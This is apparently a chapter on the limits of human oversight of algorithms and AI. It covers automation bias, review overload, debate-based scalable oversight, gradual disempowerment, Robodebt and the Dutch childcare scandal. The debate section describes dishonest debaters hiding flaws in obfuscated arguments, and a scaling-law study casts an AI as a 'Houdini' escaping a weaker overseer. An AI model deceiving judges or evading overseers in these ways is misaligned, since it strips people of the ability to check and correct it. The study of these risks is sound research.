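Trained professionals do this too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the standard categories of cancer risk. Each image came with a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

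| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

When the system's suggestion was correct, radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but were still wrong more than half the time. A hospital that measured only average accuracy with a good system could miss this, because its reviewers would look equally competent until the system failed.

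Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, used such findings to criticise the common policy of requiring people to oversee government algorithms. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require the human contribution to be "meaningful". Green argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also thought the policies could do harm, because they make it easier to justify using a flawed algorithm and let its makers and buyers shift the blame to the people who were supposed to oversee it.

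Green proposed that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it. He did not conclude that governments should drop human oversight and let the algorithms decide.

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI. About 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking, in Italy and Germany, made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair. The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not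 prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, though the participants' own biases still affected them.

In interviews afterwards, participants said that they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system. This suggests that the problem was partly how they understood their job, and not only a lack of attention. Someone who thinks her job is to pick profitable borrowers has no particular reason to look for discrimination. The experiment also concerns individual cases, in which discrimination is hard to see. A refusal that looks reasonable by itself may belong to a pattern that shows up only when someone compares hundreds of refusals. A statistician with access to all the decisions may find that pattern quickly.

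### When there is more to review

These experiments gave people a fixed number of cases, but real reviewers face a growing number because AI makes it easier to produce more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output using AI. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

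The company reached its target after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

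These shares don't show how much the total grew. For every 100 earlier pull requests, there were now about 310. The number that a person commented on rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more real reviewing than before. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Most of each reviewer's extra work was approving pull requests without comment.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and fixes did not follow AI-written changes unusually often. This somewhat supports the view that firms can safely do without human review, but the measures are crude and miss security holes, outages and code that nobody will be able to maintain in three years. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI tools and many new programs, and developers may have used AI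 mainly for safer changes.

Open-source projects show a similar but less clear trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review at 224 organisations that publish AI software. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this rate hardly changed. The rate for those with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it seems to come from a few very productive people. Among the contributors the paper calls fleet operators, presumably because they run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their work was therefore already reviewed less than other people's before such agents were in use.

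### Letting two systems argue

If people lack the time and skill to find the flaws in a system's work, another system might find them instead. This is one form of scalable oversight, a set of methods meant to let weaker judges supervise more capable systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method in which two AI systems give different answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the more truthful and useful information, and training rewards the winner.

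An addition problem shows why debate might work. Two debaters disagree about the total of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has no time to add them all up. She asks the first debater for the totals of the two halves and checks that they add up to his overall total. If his overall total is false, at least one of the half totals must be false too, and his opponent points to it. They then split that half and repeat the process. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up. She has done ten additions instead of 1,023, and needed no skill beyond adding two numbers. The method works only if it is harder to lie consistently than to expose a lie.

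Debate may not expose the flaw in every argument. The honest debater has to know which half of the argument is wrong, but he may know only that the conclusion is wrong. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that neither side can locate the mistake. The judge then sees a long case with no identified flaw.

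Irving and colleagues tried debate with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple program, saw only six pixels of each image, chosen by debaters who saw the whole image. The judge's accuracy rose from 59% with random pixels to 89% with a debate. Later experiments used language. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate questions about a story while the judges could read only the passages the debaters quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they talked to a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

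Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested more kinds of task in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate again did better than a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong side. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but it did not consistently help on mathematics and other tasks where both had the same information.

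The difference between lacking information and lacking ability matters because the worry is about systems more capable than people. People judging such a system may not understand its arguments, whereas a judge who merely hasn't read a story can understand every quotation from it.

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the ability gap directly. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, usually the weaker player, and a Houdini who tries to escape it, and rated language models in each role as chess players are rated, with Elo scores. The Guard's chance of winning is

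$P = \dfrac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$

where $E_G$ and $E_H$ are the two players' scores at the game. If the scores are equal, the Guard wins half the time. If he is 200 points behind, he wins 24% of the time, and if he is 400 points behind, 9%.

Skill at a particular game need not rise in step with general ability. Engels and colleagues modelled it as flat at first, then rising in a straight line, then flat again. In debate, where the Guard is the judge, this pattern makes a gap in general ability less damaging than the formula alone suggests. They estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time with a gap of 400 points, and less often with larger gaps. That is far better than the formula's 9%, but only slightly better than the 50% a judge would get by choosing between two answers at random.

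That estimate already allows for oversight in stages, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If the overseer wins 50% of the time across a gap of 400 points and 76% of the time across 200, two 200-point stages both succeed in $0.76^2$, or 58%, of cases, slightly better than a single 400-point step. But if the chances are 9% and 24%, two stages succeed in only 6% of cases, and the single step is better. Stages therefore help only where the overseer already has an advantage.

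These results rest on a curve fitted to games between existing language models, and nobody knows whether it will hold for much more capable systems. Judges might also improve with practice or better tools. But the results do not support the hope that debate will let a judge supervise a system no matter how far its abilities exceed hers.

### When review works

On 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet early-warning centre reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. As David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009), the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right, although he did not know what had gone wrong. (Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently confused the satellites.)

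Petrov could not explain why the system had failed, but he could still oversee it because he had several advantages. He had minutes to decide, rather than milliseconds, and no queue of other alarms to handle. As an engineer, he knew that the system was new and might be faulty. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and he doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, so he did not have to rely on the computer alone. He could also report his own judgement instead of passing on the computer's warning. Most of the reviewers in the experiments lacked at least one of these advantages.

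A person overseeing a system needs time, competence, independent information and the authority to refuse, and having more of one doesn't easily make up for lacking another. Even an excellent programmer cannot find a mistake in code he has no time to read, and a loan officer who spots a bad recommendation can do nothing about it if the bank won't let her overrule the system. Formal authority may not be enough either, because if she has to write a page of reasons whenever she disagrees with the system and none when she agrees, she will soon agree more often.

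An organisation can test whether its reviewers are equipped to catch errors by planting some. Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage and record how many the screeners notice. A bank could mix wrong recommendations into its loan officers' work and correct them before they reached an applicant. If the officers caught 40 out of 100, the bank would know roughly how much protection their review gave, at least against the kinds of error it planted.

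## How decisions pass from people to algorithms

A bank that finds that its loan officers catch only 40 of 100 planted errors can train them better or give them more time. It can also conclude that they aren't worth their salaries and let the software decide alone. Letting a system make or shape decisions that a person used to make is called delegation. It doesn't require a machine to act against human instructions, and some researchers think that enough of it could leave people with little say over their societies.

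Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made the fullest case for this in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human work and thought to function. A government that let its people starve, for example, would soon run out of taxpayers and soldiers, regardless of its constitution. They think this second protection may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen an institution that works without them.

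If AI does the work, people are needed less, so they have less deliberate influence. For example, a strike does not hurt an employer who does not need the workers. The argument does not depend on a sudden jump in AI's abilities or on hostile intentions, and it applies even if every system does just what its operator asks.

### Economy, culture and state

In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income goes to workers, a share that has stayed fairly stable for over a century. People therefore do much of the producing and also decide most of what gets produced. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a customer buying coffee. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply it because they earn money by doing so, and she can pay for it because she is paid for her own work. If AI did her work, she would lose her income, and the suppliers would lose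 a reason to make coffee. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, people moved on to others, but they could not do that if AI could do the other tasks as well.

The economics writer Noah Smith, cited in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), argues that most people could keep well-paid work even if AI were better at everything, because the amount of AI is limited. Similarly, a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on legal work. But Smith allows that if energy can be turned into more computing, it might be profitable to use energy for computers even if people starved.

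In culture, the protection is that ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them. A custom that ruined the communities that followed it tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm. AI can now write and spread texts itself. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile and sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and newspapers wrote about them. These texts ended up in the training data of later models, some of which adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues see this as an early case of a cultural pattern that spreads because machines reproduce it easily. They admit that it did little harm, and people did much of the spreading.

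States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. The best evidence that this need makes governments listen to their citizens comes from states that live on oil revenue. These states depend less on their citizens' taxes, and political scientists have found that they are under less pressure to listen. Profits from AI might reduce that pressure in many more states. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil in the North Sea and has remained one, so strong institutions can apparently survive a government's financial independence from its citizens. Norway still needs its citizens to work, though, while the state that Kulveit and colleagues imagine would not.

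### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between markets, governments and public opinion runs equally well in both directions. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, so people who lose influence in one place might regain it through another. But companies can also influence governments and the public. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape both the law and what people thought of smoking. A company that earns its money with AI has a similar reason to lobby against rules that would make it keep human staff.

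Even a sensible remedy for lost wages can leave people dependent on a government that no longer relies on their taxes. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The payments replace the lost wages, but citizens' welfare then depends on whether the government continues to treat them well.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. It is relative if people live comfortably, perhaps better than today, but have less and less say in what happens, and absolute if they struggle to meet even basic needs, for instance because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. They think disempowerment could plausibly end in human extinction. That is a much larger claim than the one about lost influence, and the examples of oil states and chatbots are weak evidence for it. Extinction would require governments to fail, over many years, to reserve enough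 land and energy for their people.

### Two banks

Competition is what is supposed to drive all this, and simple arithmetic shows how much it could do. Take two banks of equal size. The careful bank has a person review every loan and grows by 5% a year. The fast bank lets its software decide and grows by 10%. After $t$ years, the fast bank's share of their combined size is

$\dfrac{1.10^{\,t}}{1.10^{\,t} + 1.05^{\,t}}$

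or 72% after 20 years and 91% after 50. The careful bank has not shrunk. After 50 years it is more than 11 times its original size, and its staff may be very content. But people now review only 9% of the lending, so this is a case of relative disempowerment.

The result depends on what it costs to skip the review.

| Case | Fast bank's yearly growth | Its share after 20 years | Its share after 50 years |
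|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping review costs nothing | 10% | 72% | 91% |
| Bad loans cost it 5 points a year | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Bad loans cost it 8 points a year | 2% | 36% | 19% |
| The law makes both banks review | 5% | 50% | 50% |

When the losses average more than 5 points a year, the careful bank wins. The argument in *AI as Normal Technology* suggests this result wherever human checks are worth their cost.

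But losses from bad lending are seldom spread evenly over time. Suppose the fast bank grows by 10% a year for ten years, then loses 40% of its size in a crisis at the end of the tenth. That averages only 4 points a year, but one large loss damages compound growth more than many small ones, so the fast bank finishes at 1.56 times its original size and the careful bank at 1.63. At the end of the ninth year, however, the fast bank is about 50% larger than the careful bank, whose shareholders may by then have replaced its managers or sold it. Competition can therefore eliminate human review before anyone learns that it was worth keeping.

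A law that requires review stops the race only where it applies and is enforced. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more profit firms lose by following such a rule, the more they gain by evading it. The arithmetic of the two banks also applies to two countries if only one has the rule. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps unless many countries adopt them. They also suggest taxing AI revenues to pay for human participation, and using AI delegates to represent people's interests at the speed of other AI systems. But they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

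The growth rates here are invented, and real ones will vary by industry. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, skipping review has so far appeared to do little harm, but the study would have missed rare, serious failures like the one that made the fast bank lose its lead.

### Why it may be hard to go back

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why people might be unable to take decisions back from AI systems if delegation turns out badly. In its account, AI systems start by writing emails, then run projects, and later supervise departments and supply chains. Each step speeds up business, so firms need still more AI to keep pace. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take over again, and stopping the systems would cut off the goods and incomes that everyone lives on. Unlike Wiener's factory owner, these people may know that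 they should stop the systems but depend on them too much to do so.

Kulveit and colleagues add that the loop can begin before the AI works well. If students expect software to read X-rays soon, fewer will train as radiologists, and hospitals will then need the software to make up for the shortage.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare this dependence to our dependence on power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. The comparison also weakens their case. People have depended on electricity for a century without being ruled by it, because engineers understand the grid and can repair or replace it piece by piece. Dependence becomes dangerous when nobody has those skills any more, but the evidence that AI erodes skill is still limited.

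The best-known study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

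A difference of 6 points is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the study had no comparison group of centres that never used AI, and a change in the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may instead have become less attentive after getting used to a screen that marks suspicious spots for them. Either would matter for oversight, because a hospital most needs its doctors' own judgement when its system fails.

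People can lose some skills without much harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. They count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need the skill to see the world accurately, to judge it by their own values or to act on those values. By this standard, doctors lose something important if they can no longer tell when a machine has missed a tumour, but not if they forget how to file paper records.

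Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces a path from AI with general abilities to displaced workers to lost autonomy, and notes that it is difficult to intervene at the start because nearly everyone wants AI with general abilities. Most precautions therefore have to come later, when firms are already adopting the systems and dependence has begun. Chin compares this to the flash crash. The crash took minutes, but traders had spent years automating the market, and no single step in those years would have looked like the time to object.

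### What people hand over in conversation

Sharma and colleagues also measured delegation in daily life, where it is already common. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users when they wrote. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, using AI models to read them in order to protect privacy. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three dangers: that users might come to believe something false, adopt the assistant's moral judgement instead of forming their own, or let it take actions that ought to express their own values.

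| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in talk about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in talk about software development | below 1% |

Some users had Claude write entire romantic messages, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them. They then sent the messages word for word. A few regretted it afterwards and told Claude "it wasn't me". Others asked whether they should shower or eat first. Most users asked for instructions, accepted them and returned for more without being manipulated into it.

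Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three dangers, though much less often once they had acted on the advice and regretted it. This could become a feedback loop if companies train their models to produce what users rate highly. Sharma and colleagues looked for such an effect in a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and that developers use in training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated up to 32 answers to each and had the preference model choose among them. The answers it chose were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as answers picked at random. This suggests that, at least on these prompts, training with the preference model would neither encourage nor discourage the behaviour.

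In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the dangers became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. The models had changed, but users may also have become more willing to confide in them. People who rate conversations are also not typical users.

These low rates could be underestimates or overestimates. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they will have missed many people who later acted on bad advice. On the other hand, rare events are easy to overcount. The rate for severe potential for false beliefs corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If the larger model had wrongly given that rating to only one harmless conversation in a thousand, it would have produced some 1,500 false cases, more than the total reported. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within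 one level of human ratings, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels. The researchers say their method cannot give precise rates. Two of them work at Anthropic, which makes the product they studied, and the other two also helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

None of this shows that people are losing control of institutions, but Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection. They expect that people will have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win because the person simply passes on what the assistant decided, more and more work will express the assistant's judgement under a human name, even though a person is still involved in every decision.

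### Whether people would put up with it

Most of the feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe make matters worse. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that societies also contain opposing loops, in which people notice what is happening to them, interpret it, organise and resist. He thinks gradual scenarios treat technology as the force that drives history and people as onlookers, and he doubts that any society would slide into disempowerment so smoothly.

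Jedlička's examples start with the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly for rules on the use of AI, and won some of them. He expects more of this because AI threatens highly skilled people, who may be better at organising than weavers were. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, with its stronger tradition of protecting workers, may cope with the disruption differently from the United States or China.

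Jedlička argues that people's expectations about AI can affect what happens. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A belief that AI is about to take over could instead prevent a takeover, by provoking laws and protests. Jedlička calls a disruption caused by such expectations a "social singularity", and it could come well before the technology that people fear.

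The history Jedlička cites shows that people are unlikely to be passive, which is a fair criticism of Kulveit and colleagues, but it does not show that they are likely to win. The Luddites resisted power looms, but the looms stayed. Jedlička acknowledges that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts it. He does not offer a forecast of his own.

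Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They wrote that governments have always had to reckon with protest and, as a last resort, revolution, but that AI could help a state predict unrest and stop it early. They also expected AI companies to spend money to win over politicians and the public. Whether resistance works may therefore depend on when it comes. Screenwriters, for example, could win because the studios still needed their scripts.

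### Systems or owners

The software has owners, who have little reason to let it take over. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses a legal form for companies run by AI, argues that an owner will not be inclined to let an AI with different aims spend the company's assets on those aims. People will also still be able to vote and regulate AI. On this view, workers lose power to shareholders, and the danger is extreme inequality. The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful and thinks people could live on income from what they own, as pensioners do, provided that everyone accepts the same law.

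Kulveit and colleagues give two replies. The first is that AI may do so much work, so fast, that its owners cannot supervise it, and would own the business without directing it. The second, which they take from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, is that ownership does not preserve power during rapid growth. England's landed aristocrats were powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. However, the entrepreneurs were also people, and they owned the new factories. The example suggests that people whose wealth is in older kinds of assets may lose power, but it does not show that the owners of AI companies will lose power to their own machines.

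Mohseni's model helps here because it asks what people could still bargain with. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. People then need only a quarter of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that cares nothing for them will leave them that quarter only if it would lose more by doing without them. If it could produce 60% as much alone, their help is worth 40% of its output, and both sides can gain from a deal. If it could produce 90% alone, their help is worth 10%, and it does better to keep the quarter for itself. In general, a deal that leaves people better off than before is possible only if

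$\theta < 1 - x$

where $\theta$ is the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without people, and $x$ is the share of resources that people need, either to live as well as before or to keep doing their part of the work, whichever is larger.

People who are no longer useful to an AI could still bargain with it by threatening damage. Even an AI that needed nobody would have to leave people their quarter of what it produces if they could otherwise destroy more than that. Mohseni assumes that people's usefulness and their threats both give them less leverage as AI becomes more capable, and after that, their position depends on whether the AI shares their goals. He says this is an assumption, and if new tasks for people keep appearing, AI may never become independent of them.

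Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool without goals of its own, the other party in the model is whoever controls it. Everyone else then has to bargain with the owners, who will need their work less and less. Whether power goes to AI or to its owners, much the same advice applies to the majority, which is to secure rights and shares while the other side still depends on their work.

People may also care more about results than about who makes the decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, as a passenger controls where a taxi goes without driving it. This works as long as people can tell what results the systems are producing and can stop using them.

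The same test applies to owners. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but recording how often boards overrule their systems, and how their companies fare afterwards, would reveal more. A board that rejects one recommendation in ten without its company losing customers is still in charge. If every company whose board did this lost out to competitors, directors would stop overruling the systems, even though they would still have the votes to do so.

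## How states and employers already rule by algorithm

Long before anyone suggested giving AI a seat in government, states were using much simpler programs to calculate how much money people owed them. Two of these programs, in Australia and the Netherlands, did so much harm that official inquiries later examined how it had happened. Both programs stayed under human control and did roughly what the officials in charge wanted.

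### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, soon nicknamed Robodebt, to recover welfare payments that people had supposedly received by mistake. A program compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. The benefit depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records often showed only their earnings over a much longer period. As APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) explains, the scheme therefore relied heavily on "income averaging", which spread the total evenly over the whole period.

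Take a woman who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and lives on benefit for the other 13. Her average income per fortnight, in Australian dollars, is

$\dfrac{13 \times 2000 + 13 \times 0}{26} = 1000$

Suppose that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150. These rates are invented, but the real benefit also fell as income rose. Someone who earns A$1,000 would then be entitled to

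$600 - 0.5 \times (1000 - 150) = 175$

| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1 to 13 | Fortnights 14 to 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due, after averaging | none claimed | A$175 |

On these figures, she was overpaid A$425 in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$5,525, when in fact she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for people with a steady income, but many people claim benefits because their income is unsteady. Averaging can also miss real overpayments. If she had secretly earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and nothing in the rest of the year, her average would be A$500, and the program would find less than half of what she owed.

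The rule was easy to understand, and anyone who can do long division could have found this mistake. Most of the harm came from making recipients prove that the average was wrong. A woman who received a letter about a mismatch had to show what she had earned each fortnight, and if she could not, the agency could treat the average as fact. The scheme covered payments back to the 2010–11 financial year, so she might need payslips from an employer that no longer existed. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who could not answer the letters because of disability or distress. Some then heard from private debt collectors, who had an incentive to list everything the agency could do to them. Markers in the files of vulnerable people, which should have kept some of them out of the scheme, often lapsed.

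People who appealed could win, and a tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases, but the agency kept using it for everyone else. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or about 250 people a day. Appeals that correct one case at a time cannot keep up with a program that repeats the same mistake at that rate.

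The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts only in November 2019, the year the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful. By then it had wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. In a settlement the following year, it agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation, an average of A$280 for each of the 400,000 people RNZ (2025) reported were covered.

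A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify, then heard evidence that officials had ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal. In its report, quoted in Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that the scheme had caused multiple suicides, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Australia agrees record 309 million payout for Robodebt victims*. Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote in the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that she had expected to find out how such a "patently unreliable" method came into use, and was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

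New evidence from the inquiry led the claimants to appeal, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027. People who want an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began.

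### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. From 2012, the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their own share, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). It stopped the benefits of an estimated 26,000 parents without giving reasons and demanded back what it had already paid. One of them, a student named Leysner with three children under six, received a bill for more than €100,000, according to a Politico report reprinted by the AI Incident Database. The ordeal lasted nine years, and in that time she suffered depression and burnout and separated from her children's father.

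An algorithm helped choose which parents to investigate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a "risk classification model" that scored each application by how likely it was to be inaccurate. The self-learning model flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. A civil servant had to review each flagged case by hand. But Amnesty International found that the reviewers received no information about why the model had flagged a case, so they knew no more about the reason than the parents did.

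Amnesty also describes a feedback loop, and an invented example shows how one can arise. Suppose 10% of applications contain mistakes, among foreigners and Dutch citizens alike, and officials check 200 foreigners but only 100 Dutch citizens. They will find about 20 mistakes among the foreigners and 10 among the Dutch. A program that learns from the number of mistakes found will rate foreigners as twice as risky, so officials will check more of them and find more mistakes. A program that compares the share of checked applications with mistakes, 10% in both groups, avoids this error. Designers can therefore prevent the loop, but only if they know how officials chose the cases the program learns from.

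Two parliamentary inquiries did not put the blame mainly on the model. Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports that the first inquiry found ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had all played a part. The second, published as the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law", 2024), examined how this could have happened. NL Times' summary of the hearings, *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024), says the government had come to see social security as something to protect from fraud rather than a way of helping people. Stricter laws led agencies to punish innocent mistakes, while digitisation and budget cuts left people with less help filling in forms. The inquiry warned that the same thing could happen again, according to Dutch News' *Childcare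 benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

The model affected which parents came under suspicion, but the law and the officials determined what happened to them next. If the tax authority had picked parents at random instead of using the model, about as many would have had to repay the money, but foreigners would have been no more likely to be among them than anyone else. If it had kept the model but let parents correct their forms, a high score would have meant an afternoon of paperwork for a family.

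Robodebt used a fixed formula and the Dutch model learned from data, but the results were much the same. In both cases, the state treated a statistical sign as evidence of wrongdoing and left it to people with little money or time to prove otherwise. The bodies that should have corrected the mistakes failed for years to stop them. Above all, people lacked contestability, a way to challenge a decision with a real chance of changing it.

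Opacity probably made this worse in the Netherlands, since a parent who gets no reasons doesn't know which mistake to correct. It may also have delayed the scandal. The Dutch authority's use of a self-learning algorithm became public only in 2019, whereas Australia's Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, about 18 months after it started. But the Australian government continued the scheme for three years after the criticism began, so being able to understand an algorithm is not enough to stop it.

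### When a score counts as a decision

The European Union's main legal answer is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and predates today's AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person keeps the right to have a human look at their case, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

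A decision may still count as "solely" automated when a program produces a score and a person formally takes the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, had supplied a poor score for a loan applicant whom a bank then turned down. SCHUFA argued that it had only provided a number and that the bank had decided. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice disagreed, ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, people would lose their protection when one company calculated the score and another used it, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

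This test depends on what the human decision-maker does, not merely on whether there is one. If a bank turns down 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, whatever else is in their files, the score determines the outcome. If it turns down 60, lawyers could argue either way. The test fits the experiments on human reviewers, who often approved wrong recommendations they were free to reject.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. The draft lists when fully automated decisions are allowed, and would let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank could more easily defend an automatic refusal under this wording, although the applicant could still ask for a person to reconsider it.

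### What an explanation has to contain

Article 15 of the GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in a case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. The phone company had turned a customer down after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which refused to explain its assessment properly, citing trade secrecy.

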